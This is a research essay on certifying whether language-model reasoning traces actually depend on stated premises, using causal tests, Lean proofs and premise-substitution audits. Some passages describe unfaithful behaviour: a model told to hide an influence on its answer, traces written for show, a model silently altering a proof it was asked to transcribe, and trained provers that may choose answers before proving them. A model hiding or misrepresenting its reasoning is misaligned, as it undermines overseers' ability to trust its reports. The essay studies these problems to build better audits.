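Neither property implies the other. A model that always answers yes satisfies exclusivity, since nothing outside P1, P2 and P3 changes its answer, but its answer doesn't depend on those premises either. An auditor who wants to claim that only these three premises mattered, and that each of them did, needs to show dependence on each premise as well as exclusivity. *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) adapts graded versions of both properties to reasoning steps, so a step can be necessary with a probability between 0 and 1.

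Dependence can also be direct or transitive. S2 depends directly on S1 and P3, but on P2 only through S1. Nakamura counts only direct dependences, so a change in S2 after an edit to P2 is recorded as a false alarm, even though a model that reasons well should behave this way. Of the 39 false alarms in the main analysis, 3 were of this kind.

The answer can depend on S1, and S1 on P2, without the answer depending on P2. Suppose the only permitted change to P2 is "every wumpus is a dumpus", and that this changes S1 to "Alex is a dumpus". S1 then depends on P2. Suppose also that the model says no whenever S1 reads "Alex is a glumpus", so the answer depends on S1. If the model still says yes when given the altered P2, the answer doesn't depend on P2. The philosopher David Lewis equated causation with chains of dependence, but Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, object that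 causation is not always transitive. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) raises the same problem for researchers who trace causes through the parts of a neural network. A certificate about whether the answer depends on P2 therefore needs a direct test of whether changing P2 changes the answer.

### When two premises each suffice

Adding a fifth premise, P5, "Every wumpus is a dumpus," gives the model two ways to reach yes, one through P2 and P3 and the other through P5. If the auditor changes only P2 or only P5, the other route still supports the answer. By the tests for logical need and premise dependence, neither P2 nor P5 matters, even though changing both would turn the answer to no, a situation called overdetermination.

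Halpern and Pearl's example is a forest fire with two arsonists, either of whose matches would have burned down the whole forest. The ordinary legal test, whether the fire would have happened but for the first match, clears them both. Halpern and Pearl instead look for dependence under some contingency. Slightly simplified, X is an actual cause of an outcome if:

1. X and the outcome both happened.
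2. There is a setting of some other variables under which changing X changes the outcome. As long as X stays as it was, applying all or part of that setting must leave the outcome as it was.
3. X has no superfluous parts.

For the first arsonist, the contingency is that the second drops no match. For P2, it is that P5 is changed to "every wumpus is a rompus". The evidence is still only three answers from the model: yes to the original prompt, yes with only P5 changed, and no with both P2 and P5 changed. The auditor's difficulty is knowing which other premise to change.

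In *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, Halpern (2015) lets the other variables be held only at their actual values. The two matches are then a joint cause, and each match is only part of it. In the puzzle, P2 and P5 are a joint cause, as are P3 and P5, while P1 is a cause by itself because both routes need it. This version seems better for an audit because it separates premises the answer needed from premises that had a backup.

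A harder case is preemption, in which two routes could each have produced the outcome but only one did (*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, 2026). In Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock shatters it, and Billy's would have done so a moment later. If the only variables are the two throws and the bottle, the model treats both throws alike, so Halpern adds variables for whether each rock hits. Billy's rock did not hit. If we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No similar argument works for Billy's throw.

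In the audit, P2 and P5 correspond to the throws, and what the model did with them corresponds to the hits. One model might take its answer from P5 and write S1 and S2 without using them, while another works through P2 and P3. The two models could still give matching answers to every altered prompt. To tell them apart, the auditor needs evidence about the intermediate steps, which means testing mediation. Halpern and Pearl accept that a causal verdict holds only relative to a choice of variables, so the certificate has to list the variables used.

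Redundancy is common in real traces. *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations* (2026) reports that changing single steps was uninformative, apparently because models could recover the right answer from the remaining steps. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) warns that steps can look decorative for this reason even when the model uses them. It gives a rough upper bound of 1/k on the share of steps whose removal changes the answer when there are k redundant routes. A share of 0.05 could therefore mean that the model had up to 20 routes to the answer, or that the trace was written for show. The same two explanations are possible for Gemma-2-9B, which followed a planted error in school arithmetic in 3.9% of cases.

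### Why exclusivity has no short witness

For a deterministic model, two runs are enough to show premise dependence, one with the original P2 and one with a changed P2 that produces a different answer. Exclusivity is harder to show because it must hold for every permitted z. If a prompt contains 30 other sentences and each has one alternative wording, there are 2³⁰ combinations, more than a billion. A single run with a different answer refutes exclusivity, but a million runs with the same answer don't prove it because they cover less than 0.1% of the combinations.

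Complexity theory suggests that no clever method removes this difficulty in general. Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020), in *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, studied neural networks that take yes-or-no features and give a yes-or-no output. Their results for three questions were:

| Question | Complexity | Verdict with a short witness |
|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | NP-complete | Yes: the changed input |
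| Does this set of features guarantee the output? | coNP-complete | No: a counterexample |
| Does some set of at most k features guarantee it? | Σ₂ᵖ-complete | Neither, in general |

Exclusivity corresponds to the middle row. The proof in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* (2025) shows that anyone with a counterexample can confirm it by running the network once. A "yes" answer has no equally short witness in general unless NP = coNP, which most computer scientists doubt. The last row covers finding a minimum sufficient reason, also called a minimum abductive explanation. An auditor can usually avoid that search because the trace already names the premises.

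These are worst-case results. Checking a sufficient reason is easy for decision trees and for networks with no hidden layers. A particular larger network may also have a short proof, but an auditor can't count on finding one for a language model.

The top row shows that finding an answer-changing edit can be hard too. The auditor does that work, not the verifier, but the difficulty means that a failed search proves little. In one of Nakamura's problems, a step cited the premise "Stella is a bonkus". The step's conclusion stayed the same when Nakamura renamed "bonkus" throughout the prompt, but the test detected a dependence when Nakamura renamed it in that premise alone. "S1 did not depend on this premise" is also a claim about every permitted change.

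A narrower claim is easier to check. Bassan and colleagues define a probabilistic version of sufficiency, in which the answer must stay the same with probability at least δ when the rest of the input is drawn from a stated distribution. The distribution can be a finite list, so a verifier can check a list of 300 variations with 300 runs. If the list is a random sample from a larger range, the results also support a statistical claim about that range. If at least 1% of the variations in the range changed the answer, the probability that 300 independent draws would include none of them is less than 5%.

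A sample can still miss the worst case. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, measured how far disturbances to a small simulated agent's internal state moved its interpretation of a command. For disturbances of a given size, the average shift over 256 random directions was 0.095, but the largest possible shift was 0.840. A reasoning audit could similarly miss an unusual hint with a large effect if its list leaves that hint out.

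Many models are also not deterministic in practice. GPT-4o's output varied even at temperature 0, a setting meant to pick the most likely next word every time. This variation explains the other 36 of Nakamura's 39 false alarms. For such models, premise dependence has to be a claim about probabilities, for example that the chance of a "yes" differs by at least 0.5 between the two prompts. Each prompt has to be run repeatedly, but the evidence is still far shorter than a search through all other influences.

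### What the text supports and what the model used

Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, distinguish two kinds of dependence between the steps of a trace. A step has a semantically inferred dependence on the earlier steps that a reader would need to justify it. Predictive dependence is the extent to which earlier steps affect the model's probabilities for a later one. They call a trace faithful to the extent that the two kinds of dependence agree.

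For each step, they identify a minimal support set, a set of earlier steps that justifies it and in which every step is needed. They divide the model's predictive dependence into D₂, the part that comes from the support set, and D₁, the extra part that comes from other earlier steps. The unfaithfulness score is D₁ / (D₁ + D₂). In the Alex trace, S2 is enough to justify the answer, so if S1 still affects the probability of "yes" once S2 is in place, that effect counts towards D₁.

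To test the score, Liu and colleagues told a Qwen3 model that an expert had endorsed its earlier answer and instructed it not to mention this. The unfaithfulness score for the answer rose on all three data sets, by 0.019 to 0.033 from starting values of 0.029 to 0.055. The score therefore responds to a hidden influence, though the shifts are small. It had no consistent relationship with whether answers were correct.

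The score has a serious gap when used in a certificate. Every term in the formula takes the prompt as given, so the score measures how steps depend on other steps, and a model that ignored P2 could still score well. A language model also has to extract the support sets, so the verifier must trust that model's judgment as well. The distinction is still useful because a certificate can report both the needed premises that had no detected effect and the unneeded ones that did.

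### What the claim field must fix

Quigley and Maynard study whether an artificial agent's symbols are about anything, such as whether "red" directs a simulated robot to red things. They propose to audit such claims against a declared standard. Each audit has an index, E = (k, t, U, P), which gives the context, the type of meaning, the disturbances to consider and the distribution of cases. A separate specification sets the targets, measures and pass marks. Two audits with the same index can reach different results under different specifications, so a report must cite both the index and the specification. Where they set no pass mark, Quigley and Maynard give the measurement without a verdict.

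The claim field of a reasoning certificate can follow this model. It needs five entries:

- Type of dependence: logical need, premise dependence, mediation or exclusivity, and whether the dependence is direct or transitive. If a premise has a backup, the entry names both.
- Unit: one step or the final answer. When P2 becomes "every wumpus is a dumpus", S1 changes and the answer doesn't.
- Permitted changes: the replacement sentences, or the rule that generates them, and the result that counts as a pass.
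- Model version: a dated snapshot with its settings. Claude Sonnet 4 was no longer available when Nakamura came to redo the runs, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 took its place. The share of problems with an unresponsive step, 66% for GPT-4o, was 98% for this model, so a verdict on one model can't stand in for a verdict on another.
- Range of inputs: a single prompt, a finite list, or a distribution with a required rate of success.

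For the Alex puzzle, an auditor might fill in the field like this:

- Type: direct premise dependence on P2.
- Unit: the content of S1.
- Permitted change: "glumpus" replaces "tumpus" in P2 and nothing else changes. S1 must read "Alex is a tumpus" in at least 9 of 10 runs on the original prompt and "Alex is a glumpus" in at least 9 of 10 on the altered one.
- Model: GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024, temperature 0.
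- Range: this prompt only.

A claim that the final answer depended on P2 would need its own entry and its own runs. A claim that it depended only on P1, P2 and P3 would also need the full list of variations in everything else.

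## Proofs that the conclusion follows from the premises

An auditor can show that an argument needs a particular premise by giving a formal proof that the premises together entail the conclusion, and a counterexample in which the other premises are true but the conclusion is false.

To produce a formal proof, someone translates the premises and steps into a formal language and has a proof assistant check them. Much of the recent work uses the proof assistant Lean. Its kernel, a small core program, accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, whether a person or a model wrote it. The certificate then includes the formal statements, the proof, and a list of every premise and axiom the proof used.

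### A derivation for the Alex puzzle

Let a stand for Alex, and let W(x) mean "x is a wumpus". T, D, L and R are used in the same way for tumpus, dumpus, lempus and rompus. The symbol ∀x means "for every x", and the arrow means "if … then".

| Line | Statement | Follows from | Premises behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | W(a) | given | P1 |
| P2 | ∀x (W(x) → T(x)) | given | P2 |
| P3 | ∀x (T(x) → D(x)) | given | P3 |
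| P4 | ∀x (L(x) → R(x)) | given | P4 |
| S1 | T(a) | P1, P2 | P1, P2 |
| S2 | D(a) | S1, P3 | P1, P2, P3 |

In Lean the whole proof is one expression, `P3 alex (P2 alex P1)`. The part in brackets applies P2 to Alex and to the fact that he is a wumpus, which gives S1. P3 then turns S1 into S2. P4 doesn't occur in the expression, so the kernel would still accept the proof if the auditor deleted P4 from the puzzle.

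A program can list the premises that a conclusion depends on. Zhang, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Prove, Not Just to Answer*, start from the final conclusion, collect the lines it cites, then the lines that those cite, and continue until only premises are left. Here, S2 cites S1 and P3, S1 cites P1 and P2, and neither cites P4. The same procedure removes valid steps that the answer didn't need, such as "Alex is a tumpus or a lempus" if the trace had contained it.

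The list describes one proof, and other proofs of the same conclusion may have different lists. If the puzzle also contained P5, "Every wumpus is a dumpus", a shorter proof would use only P1 and P5. A proof can also cite premises it doesn't need. Zhang and colleagues check a step by using a solver to test whether the cited lines could all be true while the step is false. If S2 follows from S1 and P3, it also follows from S1, P3 and P4, so this check alone would leave an unnecessary P4 on the list. They add a stricter check that compares each step with the logical rule cited for it.

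The certificate can include a counterexample for each listed premise to show that the premise is needed. The counterexample for P2 is a world that contains only Alex, who is a wumpus and nothing else. P1 is true there, and so are P3 and P4, because there are no tumpuses or lempuses to violate them. But Alex is not a dumpus, so the conclusion doesn't follow without P2. In the counterexample for P1, Alex is none of the five things, and in the one for P3, he is a wumpus and a tumpus only. A verifier can check all three worlds by hand.

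The axioms need the same scrutiny as the premises. Lean has a placeholder called `sorry`, which stands in for a missing proof and lets an unfinished file compile. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom that a proof uses, directly or through other theorems, and exposes the placeholder. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) counts a certificate as valid only if the kernel accepts it and this list contains only Lean's three standard axioms and the assumptions that the certificate declares. The Alex proof uses no axioms. An auditor could still cheat by adding P5 to the theorem as if the puzzle had included it, so the verifier also has to compare the formal premises with its own copy of the puzzle.

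### Typed reasoning traces

The Lean expression for Alex is also a small program. P2 works like a function that takes evidence that something is a wumpus and returns evidence that it is a tumpus. This is an example of the Curry–Howard correspondence, in which statements correspond to types of data and proofs correspond to programs that produce data of those types. *Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) applies the idea to a model's reasoning on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

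GPT-5 writes its solution as a short program in which every operation has a type. Addition, for example, takes two numbers with the same unit and returns a number with that unit. A checker then builds a graph linking the numbers in the problem, through the operations, to the answer. One problem describes a raspberry bush with 6 clusters of 20 fruit and 67 single ones. The program computes 6 × 20 = 120 and 120 + 67 = 187. Both operations pass the type check, and a path runs from the three numbers to the answer.

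Perrier uses two acceptance gates:

- The looser gate requires a path to the answer and valid inputs for at least 30% of the operations.
- The stricter gate raises this to 80%, also requires consistent units in at least 80% of the operations that use them, and adds a consistency check on the result.

In another problem, Joseph spends $500 in May and $60 less in June. The program labelled the 60 as a count instead of a dollar amount, then reached the correct total of $940. The looser gate accepts this run, but the stricter one rejects it. Perrier gives different thresholds elsewhere in the paper, so a certificate of this kind would have to state its thresholds.

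Over 1,200 runs on 199 problems, 87.2% of the runs that passed the looser gate had the right answer, compared with 40.9% of those that failed it. For the stricter gate, the figures were 91.6% and 42.4%. Passing is therefore evidence that an answer is correct. Truncation may explain part of the difference, since Perrier mentions that GPT-5's output was often cut off, and a truncated run would probably both fail the gate and give a wrong answer.

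About one in eight accepted runs was still wrong under the looser gate. The low threshold could explain some of these errors, but type checks also miss some kinds of mistakes. A program that computed 6 + 20 + 67 = 93 raspberries would add counts to counts, satisfy every rule about inputs and units, and connect the numbers to the answer. Acceptance shows that the calculation is well formed, but not that its result follows from the problem.

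It also only weakly supports Perrier's larger claim that a well-typed trace certifies "computational faithfulness". Perrier compared the programs with the model's ordinary written reasoning and found that fewer than half of the operations matched in 19% of certified runs. Perrier concedes that the traces don't necessarily drive the model's answers.

*PCRLLM* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires the model to state two premises, a rule and a conclusion at each step, and the conclusion carries the identifiers of the inputs it was derived from. In the Alex puzzle, S2 would carry the identifiers of P1, P2 and P3. However, the logic includes forms of induction and abduction, which can lead from true premises to a false conclusion, so a step can follow the rules even if its premises don't entail its conclusion. Li, Wang and colleagues also found it hard to trace each stated premise back to the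 wording of the problem, so their comparison between steps checks only that the first step's conclusion reappears as a premise of the second. An invented premise could pass this check.

### Proofs that an output obeys a rule

Some questions come with official rules, such as how much tax a person owes. Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, extend proof-carrying code to such cases and call the result proof-carrying output. It works in four stages:

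1. An authority publishes a rule φ that a computer can always decide. For signed inputs x and an output y, φ(x, y) = 1 means that the output complies.
2. The AI system returns y with a proof that φ(x, y) = 1.
3. Whoever wants to act on the output has an independent program check the proof.
4. Before acting, that party records a cryptographic commitment to the query, the rule, the output, the proof, the checker's version and the time. The record goes into a ledger that allows additions but no changes. The proof itself stays private until an audit.

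Avni and colleagues built working versions for tax computation, compliance by autonomous vehicles and transparency in recommendations. If a tax office later disputes a decision, the ledger entry, unlike a proof alone, prevents whoever made the decision from substituting a better proof or claiming to have used a different version of the rule.

However, the commitment establishes only the order of the proof and the action, so the system may have found the answer before the proof. The rule φ also depends only on x and y, so two systems that reach the same y from the same x in different ways comply equally. The guarantee from Avni and colleagues does not cover free-form prose, the authenticity of inputs or the correctness of the rule, so it applies to almost nothing in a medical opinion.

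Koomullil brings proofs closer to ordinary text by drawing a trust boundary through the system. On one side are the language model and other learned components, whose outputs nobody can prove correct. On the other are the computations that use those outputs, which Lean checks. The certificate names every assumption that crosses the boundary. Some are mathematical or cryptographic and could be replaced by proofs as Lean's libraries grow. Five will remain, because they concern language, human judgement or the behaviour of the model:

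- Paraphrases that the system treats as equivalent have the same meaning.
- The scores for how far a passage supports or contradicts a claim are correct.
- The individual claims that the system extracts from an answer add up to that answer.
- The stated confidence in a reasoning step doesn't exceed the probability that the step is correct.
- Repeated samples from the model are independent.

A verifier can run the kernel and list the axioms in about a second, without access to the model's weights, prompts or settings. Koomullil also proposes adding a summary card to each answer.

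One pilot used HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from several passages. A language model split each answer into claims, and another model scored each claim against the passages. The system released an answer only if enough of it was supported and little enough was contradicted. Lean proves that the release decision follows this rule, given the scores. The system blocked all 264 answers into which Koomullil had inserted a contradiction and wrongly blocked 6.4% of 203 unaltered ones. A method based on text similarity had to block 26.6% of the unaltered answers to catch every contradiction.

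The pilot is weaker evidence for the design than it appears from these numbers. A simpler method that looked only for contradictions caught 97.7% of the altered answers and wrongly blocked 4.4%. The figures also come from the fifth version of the protocol, after Koomullil had revised the hypotheses and settings in response to earlier runs. Most of the performance depends on parts of the system that Lean doesn't check. When the scoring model received the passages one at a time instead of together, wrongful blocks rose from 6.4% to 35.0%, although the proof about the release rule remained valid.

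A second pilot, on an agent that handles files, shows the same limit even though its safety proofs use no axioms. The system blocked only 67% of the unsafe actions that Koomullil inserted, compared with 28% for a list of forbidden commands. It missed the rest because the human-written conditions didn't cover them. Koomullil accepts that the kernel can confirm that a property holds but can't establish whether it is the right property.

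### Finding hidden premises in ordinary prose

Most arguments that people want to check are in ordinary language and rely on unstated premises. A kernel finds such gaps automatically. If the Alex puzzle lacked P2, the proof would fail at S1, but a person or a model reading the prose version might fill in the missing premise without noticing.

Saldivar and Slivinski (2026), in *Theoria*, try to expose the gaps without a full translation. One model solves the problem, and another rewrites the solution as a series of states. Each state lists what the argument has established so far. Every change from one state to the next needs one of three justifications: a citation, a computation or a fact given in the problem. The rule is that

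Δ(Sᵢ₋₁, Sᵢ) ⊆ L(eᵢ),

where Δ is the set of changes between two states and L(eᵢ) is the set of changes that the stated evidence permits. Saldivar and Slivinski call this completeness of change. In the Alex puzzle without P2, "Alex is a tumpus" would be a new entry with no justification that permits it, even if it happened to be true.

To test the method, Saldivar and Slivinski planted one error in each of 95 proofs from 15 fields. GPT-5.5 judged the proofs in both formats, either one change at a time or as a whole.

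| Planted error | Caught change by change | Caught as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden premise | 29 of 32 | 20 of 32 |
| Fabricated citation | 20 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Arithmetic error | 19 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Circular reasoning | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Misapplied theorem | 13 of 14 | 13 of 14 |

Saldivar and Slivinski had predicted this pattern. A wrong number is visible in either format, but a hidden premise becomes visible only when someone has to account for every change. The same model judged both versions, so the format and the division of labour probably explain the difference. This makes the format useful for an audit, where the main risk is that the trace depends on an unstated premise.

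The advantage didn't extend to picking out correct answers. On 185 expert-level questions, the system certified 105 answers, of which 91.4% matched the answer key. When two other models rated their confidence in each answer, 92.4% and 93.3% of the 105 answers each rated highest were correct.

Theoria also does not meet the requirement for a small checker, because language models make every judgement. The models missed three of the 32 hidden premises, and nobody has yet tested them against a system trained to fool them. Every later change can be properly justified even if the first state misrepresents the problem, for example by replacing "at most" with "at least". A separate judge compares the first state with the problem, but Saldivar and Slivinski acknowledge that subtle misreadings can survive.

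### The translation gap

Formal proofs have the same weakness at the point where ordinary language becomes a formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) illustrates it with a theorem from calculus: every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. Lean accepts all three of these versions as well-formed statements:

- The faithful version says that if the set is non-empty, it has a point where the function is at least as high as at every other point.
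- The second omits the condition that the set is non-empty. It is false, because an empty set has no such point.
- The third swaps the order of "for every" and "there exists". It says that for every point there is one where the function is at least as high, which is trivially true because both can be the same point.

The second version causes little harm, since nobody can prove it. The third is dangerous because it has a valid one-line proof that has nothing to do with maxima.

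The same thing could happen in the puzzle about Alex. Suppose P3 were "every dumpus is a tumpus", and both the model and the translator reversed it. The translator would write ∀x (T(x) → D(x)), the kernel would accept the proof, and the certificate would confirm a conclusion that doesn't follow from the puzzle.

Translation errors used to be common. *Beyond Compilation* (2026) tested eight systems on 227 university-level statements. One agent produced Lean code that compiled for 87.2% of the statements, but two language models acting as judges accepted the code as faithful for only 57.7%. Human reviewers confirmed that real errors accounted for 23.8 of the 29.5 percentage points between those figures. Newer models do much better. A single judge accepted 83% of the translations by GPT-6 Astra and 83% of those by Claude Opus 5.5. A review found translation errors in only 4 of the 54 translations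 that the judge rejected, so most of the rejections were mistaken. The review didn't cover the accepted translations, which could contain errors that the judge missed.

Experts still need to check formal statements of research-level theorems. In *FormalTCS* (2026), a benchmark built from research in theoretical computer science, experts had to revise 31% of the model-drafted formal theorem statements but only 15% of the formal proofs. This difference fits the fact that the kernel catches bad proofs, but only a reader who understands the original can catch a bad statement.

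No general method will close the gap. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) proves that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical text is, in general, harder than the halting problem, which is to decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Like the complexity results for exclusivity, this result concerns the worst case, so a particular sentence may still be easy to translate. A verifier can translate the Alex puzzle in a few minutes, and should do so from its own copy before seeing the auditor's translation.

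For longer arguments, the certificate can at least name the person responsible for the translation. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) presents LARA, a language for checking the support behind research claims. Each claim appears in both prose and formal notation, with the name of the person who linked the two and a note on whether anyone has reviewed the link. The checker doesn't test whether the two versions agree, but a verifier knows which sentence to examine and whom to ask.

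### A proof can come after the answer

Even if the translation is perfect, the proof about Alex isn't evidence of how GPT-4o reached its answer, because anyone could have written the table above without running the model.

Bastounis and colleagues show that a model can supply a valid proof that differs from the reasoning it is meant to represent. They gave GPT-6 Astra an incorrect proof that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model corrected the factorisation without saying so and returned a proof that Lean accepted. In a second test, they supplied a correct proof, and the model returned a valid one that used a different argument.

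Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, which comes as a paper and Lean code. One estimate in the paper controls a function using four extra derivatives. The closest result in the code needs five, which makes it weaker, and its proof uses a different infinite series. Lean therefore confirms the main theorem but not the paper's argument for it. They take no position on whether that argument is correct.

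A reasoning audit faces this problem whenever someone translates a trace after the fact. If S1 had contained a mistake, a helpful translator might have repaired it, and the certificate would then describe better reasoning than the model's own. Theoria allows such repairs by design, since the rewriting model can try again when the judges reject a step, so the version that passes may differ from what the solver wrote. To certify the trace itself, an auditor would have to translate each step separately and forbid repairs.

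Training models to write the formal steps themselves removes the translator. *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs* proposes models that learn to prove each output correct to a verification algorithm, which is very unlikely to accept a wrong answer on any input. Zhang and colleagues apply reinforcement learning to logic puzzles like the one about Alex. Each step must name the lines it depends on, its conclusion and its rule, and earns a reward as follows:

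| Result of the check | Reward |
|---|---|
| The step isn't in the required format | 0 |
| The format is right, but the conclusion doesn't follow | 0.1 |
| The conclusion follows, but the rule is wrong or the step makes no progress | 0.3 |
| The step passes every check | 1 |

Zhang and colleagues trained four small models with a method that gives a correct final answer further credit only for the steps that lead to it, which discourages padding. The method improved all four models' accuracy on three sets of problems. Their training data gives every premise in both English and formal logic, which avoids the translation gap.

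But the model writes a passage of free-form analysis before the formal steps. It could choose an answer in that passage and then construct a proof to match. The training does not discourage this, because the rewards depend only on whether the steps are valid and the answer is right. A model trained this way may therefore become very good at proving its answers without showing whether it derived them from the premises.

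### When a sound derivation is enough

For some users, it doesn't matter how an AI system reached its result. In *Towards Trustworthy AI Results using Evidence Structures*, Bowers and Ludäscher borrow a distinction from the philosophy of science between how someone discovers a claim and how they justify it. They argue that trust in an AI system's result should rest on evidence that others can check, regardless of what produced it.

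The main example is whether N = 474,397,531 is prime. Claude first answered yes after running a short program, which a sceptic would have to trust. It then produced a Pratt certificate, which consists of the factorisation N − 1 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 251³ and the number a = 46,305,020. The user checks that aᴺ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by N, and that a⁽ᴺ⁻¹⁾ᐟᵖ does not for p = 2, 3, 5 or 251. No composite number can pass these checks, so someone who needs this prime has no reason to care whether the model calculated the answer, remembered it or guessed. Claude finally packaged the certificate and the theory behind it as a Lean project.

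I think that is right for a single answer that follows strictly from premises the user already accepts.

 It applies to a tax calculation as well, if the user accepts the published rule and the signed inputs.

The argument is weaker where the premises don't settle the answer. In one of He and Liu's examples, a checker certifies that a score of 0.71 is below 0.74. That comparison remains true even after an objection defeats the claim that the higher-scoring method is more accurate. The objection is that the improvement vanished in a different experiment when the data changed. Similarly, a proof can certify the dose calculation in a medical opinion, but the recommendation also depends on judgements that new evidence could overturn.

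Bowers and Ludäscher also apply their approach to law, where Claude turned four briefs from a US Supreme Court case into a map of 40 arguments and how they attack or support one another. Claude then wrote a script to check the map. The script tests whether every link joins two existing arguments, but it prints "Temporal consistency verified" without comparing any dates, so it would print the same message if the order were wrong. Bowers and Ludäscher say that experts still need to review the map's legal accuracy, and the script evidently needs review too.

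A sound derivation also covers only the answer it accompanies. A hospital might plan to use a model on thousands of patients, most of whose cases nobody will formalise. It would need to know whether the model's answers change when the facts about a patient change, and it can't learn that from a proof about one patient, even one the kernel has checked.

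## Records of tests that change one premise at a time

An auditor can test whether a model's answer depends on a fact about a patient by changing that fact and running the model again. Nakamura's audit does this for logic puzzles like the one about Alex, and stores enough material for a verifier to recompute every verdict.

### From an invented word to a verdict

The audit starts from the model's original trace and then tests each premise in turn:

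1. A program replaces the premise's main predicate with a word that doesn't exist, made by putting "zq" in front of the old one. For P2, "tumpus" becomes "zqtumpus".
2. The model answers the altered prompt under the same settings.
3. The program reduces each step to a standard form. "Alex is a tumpus" and "So Alex must be a tumpus" both become is(alex, tumpus).
4. It compares the standard form of each step before and after the change.
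5. It issues one of five verdicts for each pair of step and premise.

Three verdicts give the main results. "Grounded" means the step's conclusion changed when the premise did, "insensitive" means it stayed the same, and "unparseable" means the program couldn't put an output into standard form. The remaining verdicts cover changes that may have another cause, and two controls test for such causes.

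The first is a rephrasing control, which rewords the premise but keeps its meaning. If rewording P2 as "Each wumpus is a tumpus" also changes S1, the auditor can't attribute the change to P2's meaning. The second is a cascade filter, which checks whether a step changed because an earlier step did. For example, when P2 changes, S2 may change because S1 did.

### Renaming everywhere and renaming once

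The program can rename a predicate throughout the prompt (consistent substitution) or only in the premise under test (local substitution). A model that reasons correctly about Alex should respond as follows:

| Premise and word | Renamed throughout | Renamed in that premise only |
|---|---|---|
| P1, wumpus | No step changes | S1 no longer follows |
| P2, tumpus | S1 becomes "Alex is a zqtumpus" | S1 becomes "Alex is a zqtumpus" and S2 no longer follows |
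| P3, dumpus | S2 becomes "Alex is a zqdumpus" | S2 becomes "Alex is a zqdumpus" and the answer is no longer yes |
| P4, rompus | No step changes | No step changes |

Replacing a word consistently keeps the puzzle solvable, and the model can use the same reasoning with one word changed, so this tests equivariance in the sense of Pres and colleagues. In one of Nakamura's reruns, Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned without difficulty that zqfumpuses are falpuses, so Yuki is a falpus.

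This method can miss a premise that the model used, as the first row of the table shows. After consistent substitution in P1, the prompt contains the premises that Alex is a zqwumpus and that every zqwumpus is a tumpus. It still follows that Alex is a tumpus, so a model will write the same S1 whether or not it used P1. The verdict is "insensitive" in both cases, although S1 logically depends on P1.

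Local substitution can tell the two models apart. It makes Alex a zqwumpus in P1 but leaves P2 about wumpuses, so the two premises no longer connect. A model that relied on P1 should no longer write S1. If it still does, it may have ignored P1, or it may have read the odd word as a typo and corrected it. The change can also lead to an unusual answer such as "Nothing follows about Alex", which is a good response, but a program that expects every step to have the form is(alex, something) may be unable to parse it.

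### What the GPT-4o audit measured

Nakamura ran the audit on 50 ProntoQA problems with GPT-4o at temperature 0. It produced 1,127 certificates, one for each pair of step and premise. The program could match 1,031 of them to a step in the problem's known proof. The proof shows which premises each step needs, and Nakamura scored the verdicts against it.

The score is F1, which combines precision (the share of reported dependences that are in the proof) and recall (the share of dependences in the proof that the test reported):

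F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

With consistent substitution, the audit scored 0.806. A baseline that reruns the unchanged prompt five times and measures how far the steps agree scored only 0.343. A program that makes the same substitutions as the audit but compares the raw text of the steps scored 0.787. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose wording is very regular, this program scored slightly higher than the full audit, at 0.874 against 0.872. Nearly all of the useful information therefore comes from changing the premise. This is useful for a certificate because a verifier can write a text comparison in a few lines.

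The published rates for GPT-4o correspond to about 150 dependences correctly reported, 33 misses and 39 false alarms, nearly all of them due to variation between runs.

F1 measures the test and the model together, because it compares the test's verdicts with the proof, and nobody has an independent record of which premises GPT-4o actually used. If the model had ignored a premise in the proof and the test had correctly detected this, the score would have counted a miss. It would also have counted a false alarm if the test had correctly detected that a premise outside the proof distracted the model. To measure the test alone, an auditor would need models built to use or ignore particular premises.

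The auditor also has to decide how to count outputs that the program can't read. Under the protocol that combines both kinds of substitution, about 108 of the matched certificates (10.5%) were unparseable. The best combined F1, 0.819, excludes pairs without a verdict. If the auditor counts every unscored pair as "no dependence found", the score for the main test falls from 0.806 to 0.703, and the score for Claude Sonnet 4.5 falls from 0.872 to 0.836.

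A certificate should give both figures and the number of unparsed pairs for each kind of probe. Otherwise an auditor could improve the result by using a stricter parser that drops outputs that are hard to parse. The omissions may not be random, since the replies to broken puzzles, which are the ones that could show dependence on P1, are also the most likely to fail to parse.

### Why 66% is not a rate of wrong reasoning

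GPT-4o solved all 50 problems, but in 33 of them at least one step didn't change when the test changed a premise that step needed. Nakamura calls this "right answer, wrong reasoning". However, the test can't detect whether these steps relied on premises like P1, so a flawless reasoner would get the same verdict.

In the Alex puzzle, step S1 depends directly on premises P1 and P2, and step S2 depends directly on P3. For a flawless reasoner, consistent substitution would find the dependencies on P2 and P3 but miss the one on P1. Precision would be 1, recall 2/3 and F1 0.8, and the audit would wrongly list the puzzle as a case of right answer and wrong reasoning.

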